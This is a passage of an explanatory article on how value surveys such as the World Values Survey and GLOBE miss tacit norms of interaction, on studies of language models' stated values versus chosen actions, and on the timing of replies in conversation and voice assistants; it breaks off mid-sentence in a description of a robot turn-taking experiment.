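# Unspoken Norms of Interaction That Value Surveys Miss, and How AI Could Be Aligned with Them

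## What value surveys ask and what they leave out

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, cultural alignment means making a system behave in ways that suit the people of a particular culture. Researchers mostly measure it with value surveys, which ask people what they believe, approve of or find important. These surveys leave out much of what people expect from one another, such as how soon to answer a message, how openly to criticise and when to accept an offer. People tend to notice these expectations only when somebody breaks them.

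A man and a woman who work on the same project could give the same answers to a value survey and still offend each other. Both care about their work, and both would say that children should learn respect for other people. On Friday he sends her a draft. She reads it at once and replies within ten minutes with a list of its faults, because she thinks a quick, plain answer shows that she takes a colleague seriously. The reply hurts him, because he thinks that nobody reads carefully in ten minutes and that a considerate reader starts with what is good. He waits until Wednesday to reply so that he won't answer in anger, and she thinks he is sulking.

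### What the interviewers ask

The largest survey of this kind is the World Values Survey. It has run in waves since 1981 and covered over 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page at the University of Michigan. A sister project, the European Values Study, shares a core of questions with it. The joint data for 2017 to 2022 include answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice.

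In one item, interviewers show respondents a list of eleven qualities that children can learn at home and let them pick up to five. "Good manners" is first on the list and "obedience" is last. In another, interviewers read out possible near-future changes, including "greater respect for authority", and ask whether each would be good, bad, or something the respondent does not mind. Both items relate to everyday conduct, but neither measures which behaviour people consider polite or respectful. If 80 per cent of a population pick good manners, we know that manners matter to them, but another population could give the same result and still find the first one's habits rude.

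Some items concern behavior. Respondents report how often they pray and whether they discuss politics with friends frequently, occasionally or never, but not how they and their friends handle disagreement. The World Values Survey (2025) call for new country teams lists the themes of the wave that began in 2024, including family and religion, happiness, political trust, migration, corruption and science. None of the listed themes is about how people conduct a conversation. The call also allows each country team to add up to 40 questions of its own, so a team could ask about reply times or polite refusals.

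The survey exists to track how values change, so none of this is a defect in it. Problems arise when AI researchers use the answers as a standard for how a machine should treat people.

### From answers to an alignment score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also answer survey questions. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares a model's answers with those of people in different countries. It uses 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international polls. For each question, the researchers compared the probability the model gave each answer option with the share of people in each country who chose it. When no country was named, the model's answers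 were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers chose these surveys partly because multiple-choice answers are easy to score. They also warned that the surveys were not designed for language models and that readers should treat the results with caution.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses answers to only ten questions to place countries and models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, whose axes run from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. OpenAI's GPT-4o landed 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan on this map. Adding one sentence that told the model to answer as an average person born and living in Jordan reduced its distance from Jordan to 0.36. The same instruction for Finland increased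 its distance from Finland to 2.43.

The arithmetic behind such scores is simple. Suppose that 60 per cent of a population call greater respect for authority a good thing, 30 per cent do not mind and 10 per cent call it bad, while a model's answers split 80, 15 and 5. (The figures are invented.) Take the difference at each option, ignore its sign, add the differences up and halve the sum:

½ × (|0.60 − 0.80| + |0.30 − 0.15| + |0.10 − 0.05|) = ½ × 0.40 = 0.20

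*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares a model's answers with a human group's using total variation, the share of the model's answers that would have to move to another option for the two to match. A score of 0 means a perfect match, 0.2 means a fifth of the answers would have to move, and 1 means no overlap. The paper averages this score over all questions and groups in its benchmark, which draws partly on World Values Survey items. Spreading the answers evenly over the options scored 0.363, and the best model of the time scored 0.226.

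Other teams measure distance differently. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions derived from the survey to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Where the options have an order, they measure how far the answers have to move along the scale, so a move from "good" to "bad" counts for more than a move from "good" to "don't mind". On the invented figures, that gives 0.125 instead of 0.20. Their average gaps between model and population ranged from about 0.27 to 0.35, and wording affected the result. GPT-5.4 scored 0.341 when it was asked the questions in the local language and 0.270 when it had to predict what a person from the country would answer.

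Whichever distance one picks, it is calculated from the same two lists of shares, so it doesn't depend on how the model conducts a conversation. Two chatbots could both score 0.20 even if one interrupts, flatly contradicts its user and takes every polite "no, thank you" at face value, while the other waits, softens its disagreement and offers again.

The survey could still serve as a proxy for manners if manners followed from values. This has some support among people, whose answers to the survey correlate with their behaviour outside it, as Tao and colleagues point out. They don't assume the same of models, which may arrive at their answers very differently. More recent evidence supports their caution. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared models' multiple-choice answers with what they write freely, and found that they often recognise a country's documented behaviour without producing it,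 so multiple-choice scores are too high. Giving the models evidence about a country's values did not fix this. With that evidence alone, they still did 20 to 22 points better on five Anglophone countries than on 70 others. The gap fell to between 5.8 and 7.3 points only when they were also given the country's name, presumably because the name brought in knowledge of local behaviour that the values did not contain.

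### Thirteen questions in many languages

In a careful use of the survey method, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether a model's answers match a population's moral judgements when it is prompted in that population's language. They chose thirteen items with matching wording in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Respondents rate how justifiable acts such as dodging a fare, accepting a bribe, divorce, euthanasia or the death penalty are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers put each item to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten times in each language used for interviews in a country, and averaged the answers. For countries with several languages, they weighted the averages by each language's share of the interviews, so the Swiss score is about 70 per cent German, 25 per cent French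 and 5 per cent Italian.

The model's judgements changed with the language, but languages that produced similar judgements did not group by known language family. Its judgements were closest to those of the surveyed population in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model's answers differed less between WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest of the world than people's answers did. The pattern varied by topic. The model condemned fare-dodging, tax cheating and bribery almost everywhere. Its answers on divorce, abortion and similar matters clustered within the range typical of WEIRD countries, while its answers on political violence varied more than people's answers do.

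Two things limit these results. The model is several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. The authors chose it because so many people had used models of its generation. Language is also a rough proxy for a person's culture. Argentina, Chile and Mexico all held their interviews in Spanish, so all three get the same model score, and the method cannot show any differences between them.

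Before each item, the model received the instruction "Respond exclusively to the question without adding comments." This is sensible for collecting a number between 1 and 10, but it also removes the greetings, hedges, apologies and variation in length where a model's manners would show.

### Norms without an agreed wording

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, distinguish values from norms. A value, such as equality, is an abstract priority that holds across situations. A norm is an expectation about conduct in a particular role and setting, and people maintain it partly through approval and disapproval. They reviewed 281 papers on alignment and found that the most common label for what a system was meant to do was "underspecified". Their search left out the keyword "norm" because it brought up too many irrelevant papers, so the review is a poor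 guide to how much work on norms exists. Some researchers now make this distinction when they define their scope. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) limits its subject to "cultural value alignment" and acknowledges that cultural alignment in general may also include communication, conventions and practices.

Norms differ in whether anyone can state them. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) call a norm explicit if the community has a standard wording for it, as with a law or a proverb, and implicit if it doesn't. Their main example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to the person one is talking to. If asked, people in a single town will name different distances, and a few will show one with their hands, but they more or less agree on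 when somebody is too close. Similarly, in countries where people tip, everyone knows that leaving nothing is wrong, but hardly anyone could write down the rule for the right amount. On this account, people apply an implicit norm by recognising a case, whereas an explicit norm lets them reason from a rule.

Explicit and unspoken norms can conflict. Leibo and colleagues describe a road where the sign allows 65 miles per hour but other drivers expect 75, so they honk at a motorist who obeys the sign. The paper calls the honk a sanction, meaning any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval. Sanctions also depend on convention, so a newcomer can miss both the norm and the correction. The paper cites the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada and failed to understand repeated warnings against showing emotion in public. Her hosts had to reproach her more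 and more strongly before she realized they were doing so.

The term "tacit norm" covers a little more than Leibo's implicit norms. It means a shared expectation about behaviour that people follow and enforce, usually without stating it and sometimes without being able to. Anybody could state the norm against telephoning a colleague at eleven at night if asked, but most people could not describe the proper distance to keep in conversation.

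Edward T. Hall, an American anthropologist who helped to train diplomats in the 1950s, made such rules a subject of study. In *The Silent Language* (1959) he argued that people communicate through time and space much as they do through words, and that they learn most of the rules by imitation, without noticing. An American visitor to a Latin American office may feel insulted by a wait that is hardly a wait by local standards. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) Hall described four zones of distance: intimate, up to about 45 centimetres; personal, to about 1.2 metres; social, to about 3.6 metres; and public beyond that. He based them on middle-class adults, mostly from the north-eastern United States, and warned against applying them to everyone else. Much of his evidence was observation and anecdote, so his figures are more useful as a starting point than as a standard.

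### Three ways to miss a norm

The simplest reason a questionnaire misses a norm is that it has no question about it. The World Values Survey has none about how quickly people should reply or how they should refuse. People could probably say something useful about both, so adding questions would be an easy fix.

People cannot accurately report some norms, such as how far apart to stand when talking, however well an interviewer words the question. Their reactions to particular cases show that they know the norm, but they can't state it accurately as a rule or a number. A researcher therefore has to measure what they do, or show them cases and record their reactions.

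People sometimes report one thing and do another. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a standard 40-item value questionnaire with choices in thousands of everyday scenarios, and found only a modest correspondence, in people as well as in language models. Choosing an option in a written scenario is still a kind of answer, so the study does not establish how far actual behavior departs from the questionnaire answers. The GLOBE surveys of managers, which ask separately how a society is and how it should be, find a related gap between practices and values.

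To tell these failures apart, a researcher has to both ask people and watch them. If their answers agree with one another and match their behavior, the norm was missed only because no one had asked about it. If their answers vary but they judge particular cases alike, they are following a norm they cannot report. If their answers agree with one another but don't match their behavior, people are not doing what they say. A single norm can show more than one of these patterns. On the road with the 65-mile limit, for example, a driver may tell an interviewer the posted limit but be unable to give an exact figure for the speed other drivers will tolerate.

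The distinction matters to whoever writes an alignment target, the description of good behaviour that developers train or instruct an AI system to meet. If surveys have not asked about a norm, they can add questions about it. If people cannot report the norm, more questions will mostly add noise. When people say one thing and do another, developers must choose which the system should follow, even if the data are perfect.

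## Stated values and reported practices in the GLOBE surveys

Most value surveys mainly ask people what they want or approve of. The Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness programme (GLOBE) also asked people how things are in their society. Between 1994 and 1997, some 170 collaborators surveyed about 17,000 managers at local food-processing, finance or telecommunications firms in 62 societies, according to *What did GLOBE really measure?* (2006) by the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede. Hofstede was not neutral, since GLOBE had modelled itself on his study of IBM employees and then changed the approach.

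GLOBE's survey questions came in pairs, one about how things are and one about how they should be. In one item, reprinted in Maseland and van Hoorn's *Explaining the negative correlation between values and practices* (2009), managers rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether people in positions of power try to "increase their social distance from less powerful individuals" or to decrease it. A later item changed "try to" to "should try to" but kept the rest of the wording and the scale. GLOBE calls the "as is" answers practices and the "should be" answers values.

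This pair belongs to power distance, one of GLOBE's nine cultural dimensions. Two appendices in London Metropolitan University's repository, *Descriptive Statistics of GLOBE Cultural Practices* and *Descriptive Statistics of GLOBE Cultural Values*, list scores for twelve countries, and a higher score means more power distance. American managers put their society at 4.88 as it is and 2.85 as it should be. Turkish managers reported more power distance than the Americans did (5.57) and wanted less (2.41). New Zealand managers reported almost the same level as the Americans (4.89) but thought it should be 3.53.

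Managers in all twelve countries wanted less power distance than they saw. On seven of GLOBE's nine dimensions, societies whose managers reported more of something tended to have managers who wanted less of it. The opposite would happen if managers in every country wanted exactly two points less than they saw, because those in the countries with the most power distance would still want the most, and practices and values would correlate perfectly. The table gives the correlations, which can run from −1 to +1, with definitions condensed from GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study*.

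| Dimension | What it covers | Correlation between practices and values |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance | Relying on rules and procedures to make life predictable | −0.62 |
| Institutional collectivism | Institutions that reward sharing and collective action | −0.61 |
| Power distance | Accepting authority and status privileges | −0.43 |
| Future orientation | Planning, investing and delaying gratification | −0.41 |
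| Humane orientation | Rewarding fairness, generosity and kindness | −0.32 |
| Performance orientation | Rewarding improvement and excellence | −0.28 |
| Assertiveness | Being confrontational and aggressive with others | −0.26 |
| In-group collectivism | Pride in and loyalty to family or organisation | +0.21 (not significant) |
| Gender egalitarianism | Keeping gender inequality small | +0.32 |

These tendencies have many exceptions. Moroccan managers reported even more power distance (5.80) than Turkish managers did, but they also wanted more of it (3.11) than American managers did.

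### Wanting less of what one has

The result puzzled GLOBE's researchers, who had expected people to build societies in line with their values. Maseland and van Hoorn think a basic principle of economics explains it: the more people have of something, the less they value a little more of it. They imagine a government that takes bread from its citizens and destroys it. In a survey, the citizens would say that those in power are reducing bread consumption and should increase it. If the government then supplied far too much bread, the same people would say that those in power are increasing consumption and should reduce it, even though their culture and their taste for bread had not changed.

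On this account, a survey mixes up the weight a person gives to bread in general, which is close to what most people mean by a value, with the worth of one more loaf, given how many the person already has. As an illustration not taken from the paper, suppose the worth of another loaf is the weight divided by the number of loaves. Someone with a weight of 2 and ten loaves gets 2/10 = 0.2, and someone with a weight of 1 and five loaves gets 1/5 = 0.2. A questionnaire that measured the worth of the next loaf would give both people the same score.

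Turkish managers' "should be" score for power distance is lower than the American one. But the Turkish managers may only have meant that they want somewhat less distance than they see around them, which could still leave more formality than an American would expect. A developer who took both scores at face value might make an assistant less formal with Turkish users than with American ones.

The explanation has gaps, which Maseland and van Hoorn partly concede. It doesn't account for gender egalitarianism, where the correlation is positive, or for in-group collectivism, where there is no clear correlation. Maseland and van Hoorn conclude that surveys capture both quantities in unknown proportions. Brewer and Venaik object that the principle was made for material goods and that hardly any GLOBE item contains the word "more" or "less". Taras, Steel and Kirkman, who review the dispute in *Negative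 practice–value correlations in the GLOBE data* (2010), find neither objection decisive, because people can have enough of many things besides goods, and a scale from "aggressive" to "non-assertive" prompts respondents to think in terms of more and less even without those words.

Maseland and van Hoorn also suggest a better kind of question. Respondents imagine that their society no longer exists and choose among four others, ranging from very free and very unequal to not at all free and very equal. They then report the state they prefer instead of the change they want, though Maseland and van Hoorn doubt that anyone can entirely forget present circumstances.

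### Flaws in the questions

Hofstede blames the negative correlations on the questionnaire, whose items are abstract and far from a manager's daily concerns, such as whether a society spells out its "requirements and instructions" in detail. To answer, a manager at a local food company would need to know how other societies compare, and few do. So Hofstede thinks respondents compared their society with an ideal and complained about the difference. He points out that the two dimensions without a negative correlation concern relationships between men and women and between parents and children, which everyone knows at first hand.

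Hofstede's best evidence is that the higher a country scored on his uncertainty avoidance index, the less GLOBE's managers tended to describe their society as giving citizens clear instructions (a correlation of −0.62). He takes this to mean that people who badly want rules notice wherever one is missing. However, GLOBE's practice scores for power distance rose with his power distance index (+0.57), so the managers' descriptions did not run opposite to his indices on every dimension.

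Maseland and van Hoorn reply that such complaining would make practices differ from values without making the two correlate negatively. This seems hasty, because if the societies that most want rules also complain most about their absence, the highest "should be" scores will go with the lowest "as is" scores, producing a negative correlation. The two explanations predict the same pattern but differ on whether the reported practices are accurate. Researchers could separate them by measuring a practice independently of the survey, for example by counting how often junior staff contradict their bosses in meetings. The negative correlation between "should be" scores and this measure should persist if people simply want less of what they have plenty of, but weaken or disappear if the survey correlation comes from the complaining.

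Hofstede also distinguishes the desired, what people want for themselves, from the desirable, what they think people in general ought to want. The two can differ on deference. In countries where IBM employees preferred a more directive boss, they also agreed more often that employees in industry should have more say in management's decisions. GLOBE's "should be" items concern the desirable, so they may be a poor guide to how a respondent would like a superior, or an assistant, to behave.

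Taras and colleagues also point to weaknesses in the survey design. Managers answered the "as is" items first, which may have led them to treat the later items as requests for a correction. Some cultures favour the ends of a scale and others the middle, and questions that call for criticism of one's own society may widen such differences. The correlations can also mislead when countries barely differ. Suppose half of a group of countries score 9 for a practice and 8 for the matching value, and the other half score 8 for the practice and 9 for the value. Every country has high scores on both, but the correlation is −1. The power-distance figures are less extreme, but across the twelve countries listed, practices range only from 4.73 to 5.80 and values from 2.41 to 3.53. Managers in all twelve generally report a fair amount of hierarchy and want less, and the dispute is about modest differences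 between countries.

GLOBE also published only national averages. Other research on individuals consistently finds that people who value something more also practise it more, so Taras and colleagues would like to see GLOBE's data for individuals. They regard the question as open and suspect that the mix of causes differs between dimensions. That still seems the fairest conclusion, because marginal value most neatly explains the seven negative correlations, while Hofstede better explains the exceptions.

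### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

People judge most qualities by comparison with those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call the resulting distortion the reference-group effect. (A Likert scale is a row of options such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) In their example, a man of 5 feet 9 inches feels a little tall where the average man is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 feels a little short where the average is 6 feet. If both rate their height on a scale from "short" to "tall", the shorter man gives the higher rating.

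The effect could hide the differences that matter for manners. A woman from a reticent town may call herself blunt for a remark that people in a blunt town would hardly notice, so her rating could match that of a blunter man there. Heine and colleagues found that experts on both regions agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but rating scales of traits, attitudes and values did not show this difference. When the researchers changed whom respondents compared themselves with, the expected difference grew. People from different cultural backgrounds also differed more on collectivism when they lived in the same country, where they presumably share more of their standards of comparison, than when they lived in different countries.

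*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* challenges this idea by testing it on social status, with data from the World Values Survey and another international programme. Average self-rated status rose strongly with national wealth, whereas it should have been about the same in rich and poor countries if people compared themselves only with their compatriots. This is evidence against the effect being universal. It is weaker evidence about manners, because people everywhere have some idea of how the rich live but know far less about how long a polite pause lasts abroad.

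GLOBE mostly asked managers about their society rather than themselves, so the effect doesn't apply directly. But a manager who has only worked in steep hierarchies has the same problem when asked whether their society's hierarchy is steep.

### What GLOBE did not observe

GLOBE's practice scores, like its value scores, come from managers' ratings on a questionnaire, not from observation of what people did. GLOBE therefore compares two kinds of statement, and its negative correlations do not show that people's observed behaviour contradicts their values. The managers also had a stake in some of their answers, because a question about people in positions of power is partly a question about managers. Hofstede recalls that bosses and subordinates at IBM gave dramatically different accounts of how the bosses led.

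Researchers could use an "as is" question to learn something about whether juniors may contradict a superior, but they would learn much less about the pause or lowered voice that makes the contradiction acceptable.

### Stated values and chosen actions in language models

Researchers have since given GLOBE's items to language models. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) compares American and Chinese models on numerical ratings and on open-ended answers, using a jury of other models to score the open-ended answers. Researchers can also easily compare the values a model states with the actions it picks.

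*Knowing But Not Doing* did this with ten models and 47 Americans. Its questionnaire covers ten basic values, including security, tradition, power and benevolence, and its dilemmas come from 3,000 Reddit posts. In one, a separated mother learns that her three-year-old will visit his father's new girlfriend, although the parents had agreed to discuss such visits first. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting, focus on the child having fun or remind the father of shared family values. Each option stands for one value, so a respondent's choices produce a second profile of ten numbers.

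The questionnaire and dilemma profiles correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each profile has only ten numbers, so that difference means little. Some of the mismatch between people's two profiles also comes from inconsistency, since participants who saw the same dilemma twice gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time. On average, people and models agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the dilemmas, so the type of question mattered more than whether a person or a model answered it.

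One reason may be that the mother's four choices differ in how openly she confronts the father, as well as in the values they express. Someone who cares a good deal about having a say might still propose a meeting because insisting would be rude or would backfire. The researchers would count that as a gap between values and action, but it could equally be tact.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that models state with the actions they choose in the context of particular countries. The study combined 12 countries, 11 topics, such as work, health and religion, and 56 values. For each combination, a model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it, which produced 14,784 actions. Seven models then stated whether they agreed with a value in a given setting and, separately, chose between its two actions. The paper reports substantial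 misalignment between the stated values and the chosen actions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o-mini had the highest average, 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 0.179. Several models did worse on African and Asian countries than on North American and European ones.

The same paper contains a milder set of figures. Statement and action disagreed in 14 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the model, so they agreed in more than four out of five. The headline score looks worse because it is an F1 score, which leaves out every case in which the model endorsed the value both times. Take 1,000 invented cases, in which a model endorses the value twice in 700, rejects it twice in 100 and contradicts itself in 200. It agrees with itself 80 per cent of the time, but its F1 score is

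(2 × 100) / (2 × 100 + 200) = 0.5

The 80 per cent figure, in turn, overstates the model's consistency, because two unrelated sets of answers that each endorsed four values in five would match 68 per cent of the time by chance. These models' statements seem to be only a weak guide to their choices.

Some of the mismatches are also debatable. One model endorsed loyalty in an American religious setting and then chose to criticise fellow believers publicly when it disagreed with them. Whether that is disloyal depends on a congregation's tacit norms about dissent. Another model rejected "social power" at work in India and then chose to delegate tasks and hold a team to its deadlines, which many people would consider ordinary management rather than a pursuit of social power.

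Questionnaires designed for people might suit language models badly. Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), using 300 items about habits peculiar to language models, such as refusing too often or adding unwanted disclaimers. The models' self-reports barely matched how 151 people rated their responses, with an average correlation of 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

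In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models were about as consistent as people when they answered a detailed questionnaire and did the matching task in one session. Most became far less consistent when the two were in separate sessions. Separate sessions are closer to ordinary use, since few users begin a conversation by giving the model a questionnaire.

### Claude's answers and Claude's advice

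In one test, the direct and indirect answers seem consistent. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 55 World Values Survey items on which countries differ widely. The model received each item five times as a plain survey question and once as a request for advice. For instance, the item on whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a father whose son has just come out and whose relatives disagree about what to do. A second copy of Claude read the advice and placed it on the survey's scale.

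When asked directly, Claude often chose an end of the scale. On 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers, its position fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. It rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time, while the highest national average was 9.02. The survey instruction made Claude more willing to answer but hardly changed its answers. Without the instruction, refusals rose from 15 to 44 per cent, but on the 33 items Claude answered both with and without it, the positions correlated at 0.98.

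According to Pourdavood, the advice expressed the same values as the direct answers. The paper doesn't give an item-by-item correlation between the two, so the strength of the agreement is unknown. The copy of Claude that did the coding never gave a score above 9 on a ten-point scale, so no score could exactly match a direct answer of 10. A human coder closely agreed with it on a sample of 40 responses. But Contreras found that on one trait, responsiveness, models' self-descriptions matched model judges' ratings much better than people's ratings (0.53 against 0.18), which is a reason for some caution about a model's judgment that Claude is consistent.

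Agreement of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that Claude knows itself, either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that a model's forecast of its own behaviour may rest on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, which another model would have too. That may not matter to a developer who only wants to know what Claude will advise, but it does matter where Claude differs from the typical assistant, because the general knowledge would be misleading there. The choice of topics may also have increased the agreement, since equality and tolerance are close to the wording of Claude's principles and training may have pushed the answers and the advice in the same direction.

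Pourdavood also added a sentence to each request saying which of twelve countries the user was writing from. Claude's advice changed position in only a quarter of the cases where a comparison was possible, and 60 per cent of those changes were towards the views of the country named. A single sentence is a weak test of whether Claude can adapt.

The advice also showed how openly Claude took sides, which the numbers from the direct questions did not. Claude presented several views and leaned towards one in 61 per cent of responses, gave a plain recommendation in 30 per cent, and left the matter to the user's culture or values in under 4 per cent. It was directive four times out of five on gender and the family, but less than one time in five on religion. This mix was largely the same whether the user wrote from Sweden or Egypt. None of the 55 items covers how openly an adviser should take sides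 in a stranger's family quarrel, so there is no stated value to compare with this part of Claude's behaviour.

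## The timing of replies in conversation and in voice AI

A survey could hardly ask people how long they wait before answering a question, because the wait is usually about a fifth of a second and nobody counts it. But people do notice when it is too long. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reproduces a telephone call in which a man asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday. After about two seconds of silence, he answers "Probably not" himself.

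Researchers measure the timing of replies from recordings. They mark when one speaker stops and the next one starts, then subtract the first time from the second. If a question ends at 10.0 seconds and the answer starts at 10.2, the gap is 200 milliseconds (ms). If the answer starts at 9.9 seconds, the result is −100 ms, meaning the speakers overlapped.

### Yes-or-no questions in ten languages

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known comparison. It used video recordings of everyday talk in ten languages and timed only the responses to yes-or-no questions, so that the results would be comparable. Each language contributed between 95 and 247 questions (Cosper and Pika, 2025, *Human turn-taking development*). The average response came after 208 ms. Averages ranged from about 7 ms for Japanese speakers to 469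 ms for Danish speakers (Horton and Singleton, 2022, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*).

The Japanese average is only 7 ms because many responses begin before the question has ended and many begin after it, and the two nearly cancel out. Medians differ less between languages than averages do. A passage quoted in Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* gives medians of 0 ms for English, Japanese and two other languages, and 300 ms for the slowest three, which include Danish and Lao. In every language, the most common timing was between 0 and 200 ms.

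Stivers and colleagues stress the "striking universals" across the languages. In all ten, people seem to avoid both long gaps and long overlaps. Whatever the language, responses also came faster when they answered the question, when they confirmed rather than denied, when they included a nod or head shake, and when the person asking was looking at the person responding. On their account, the languages differ in how long a silence has to last before it feels like a delay. They found no sign that related languages or similar cultures had similar delays.

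The 462 ms difference between the Danish and Japanese averages is small compared with a two-second turn. But Levinson and Torreira cite experiments in which a gap of 600 ms was enough to make listeners suspect an unwelcome answer, and work suggesting that people don't perceive gaps below 120 ms. Most of what a pause can convey therefore falls within a range of about half a second, and the two languages' averages are almost that far apart.

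### Longer silences and a lower average

*Expanded transition spaces* (Gardner and Mushin, 2015) reports much longer silences in conversations among speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. The main speakers were five elderly women, most of them sitting on a porch or veranda. After one woman asked another a question, up to about 1.5 seconds could pass without any sign of trouble. When nobody in particular was due to speak, the silence often lasted several seconds. At one point a woman told the other two to hurry up so that they could leave. One agreed after 1.2 seconds and the other after a further 2.4 seconds, but neither started to leave.

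Gardner and Mushin suspect that the occasion affects the length of silences more than culture does, since people who know each other well and have nothing to get done feel little pressure to keep talking. They do not conclude that Garrwa speakers follow different rules. The Garrwa women in the study sometimes answered at once, overlapped slightly or gave way when two of them started together, just as English speakers do. The researchers also found silences of around four seconds between Anglo-Australian couples at home in the evening or on a long drive. Their explanation seems plausible, but the study has no recordings of Garrwa speakers in a hurry, for instance in a shop or a clinic. A developer who made a voice assistant slower to reply to all Garrwa speakers would be generalising from five women in relaxed conversation.

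In a larger study, *From text to talk*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022) timed 674,223 changes of speaker in 24 languages. The average gap was 59 ms, and 46 per cent of turns began slightly before the previous one had ended. They regard this as a replication of the ten-language study, because the averages for most languages again fell within a narrow range. Cosper and Pika go further and take the data to show much less variation between languages. The lower average alone can't show that, since 24 languages could average 59 ms and still differ a great deal.

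These studies also measured different things. Stivers and colleagues timed only responses to yes-or-no questions, and because they had video, they could count a nod as a response. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld counted every change of speaker in two-person talk, including short signals such as "mhm", which often overlap with the other person's speech. Timing only responses to questions probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld could pick out likely questions and answers in ten languages, and found that their timing was not radically different from the rest. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* mentions a similar result for Dutch. Gardner and Mushin measured by hand to the nearest tenth of a second and counted an audible in-breath as the start of a turn. Four of their five recordings had no video, so a silent nod would have looked like a gap. The results for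 Garrwa, Danish and the 24-language average are therefore not directly comparable.

### How listeners judge a pause

Recordings show what people do but not what bothers them, so researchers can play people the same exchange with different pauses and ask what they think of the speaker. Matzinger and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 Chinese listeners, in an experiment that the University of Vienna's *New study* announcement describes. The listeners heard short conversations in Chinese in which the reply came after either 0.2 or 1.2 seconds. The people replying were either native speakers or Polish learners with a noticeable accent.

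Listeners judged native speakers less willing to help after the longer pause. The pause barely changed how willing learners seemed, apparently because listeners made allowances for them speaking a second language. When the question tested knowledge, a long pause made both groups seem less sure of the answer. In an earlier study, Polish listeners judged Polish conversations in almost the same way.

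This is good evidence that a long pause means much the same thing in China and Poland. It can't show whether a pause starts to seem long at the same point, because the experiment used only two pause lengths and 1.2 seconds is probably long in both countries. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld cite an earlier comparison of American, Italian and Japanese listeners, in which silences began to matter after a few hundred milliseconds but the exact point differed between cultures. Both results fit the idea of a common system with local variations.

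### Why a shorter wait causes interruptions

Suppose that a voice assistant always starts its answer 500 ms after the user stops talking. Compared with the averages for yes-or-no questions, it would be late by

500 − 469 = 31 ms in Danish
500 − 7 = 493 ms in Japanese

If the assistant paused for the same fixed time before every answer, a Danish user probably wouldn't notice, but a Japanese user would wait about half a second longer than usual and might hear reluctance when the assistant was about to say yes. The fixed delay also removes a cue in both languages, because people tend to confirm faster than they deny.

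Traditional voice systems treat a user's turn as finished after a set length of silence, called the silence threshold, and only then start to work out a reply. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (Skantze and Irfan, 2025) explains why this forces a choice between slow replies and frequent interruptions. It gives the example of a customer who orders a burger, pauses, adds some fries, pauses again and adds a milkshake. If each pause lasts 0.7 seconds (an invented figure), a system with a one-second threshold waits for the whole order, while one with a half-second threshold starts to reply before the customer has mentioned the fries.

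No silence threshold solves this, because pauses within a turn aren't reliably shorter than pauses at the end of one. Levinson and Torreira report that silences are on average about 140 ms longer when the same speaker continues than when someone else takes over. Even the shortest threshold also can't reproduce the Japanese average, because the system has to detect silence before it reacts, and many Japanese responses begin before there is any silence.

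A speaker needs at least 600 ms to plan even one word, according to Levinson and Torreira, so someone who answers after 200 ms must have started planning while the other person was still talking. Listeners predict when a turn is about to end from the grammar, the intonation and the point of the conversation.

Skantze and Irfan gave a robot a rough version of this ability. One model used the words so far to estimate how likely the user's turn was to be complete. Another used the audio to predict who would be speaking over the next two seconds. The robot began preparing replies before the user had finished, and could start speaking after half a second or wait for up to three. The researchers compared it with a standard version that waited for about a second of silence and then took another second and a half to reply. Thirty-nine native English speakers talked to both versions about ethical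 dilemmas, for seven minutes each.

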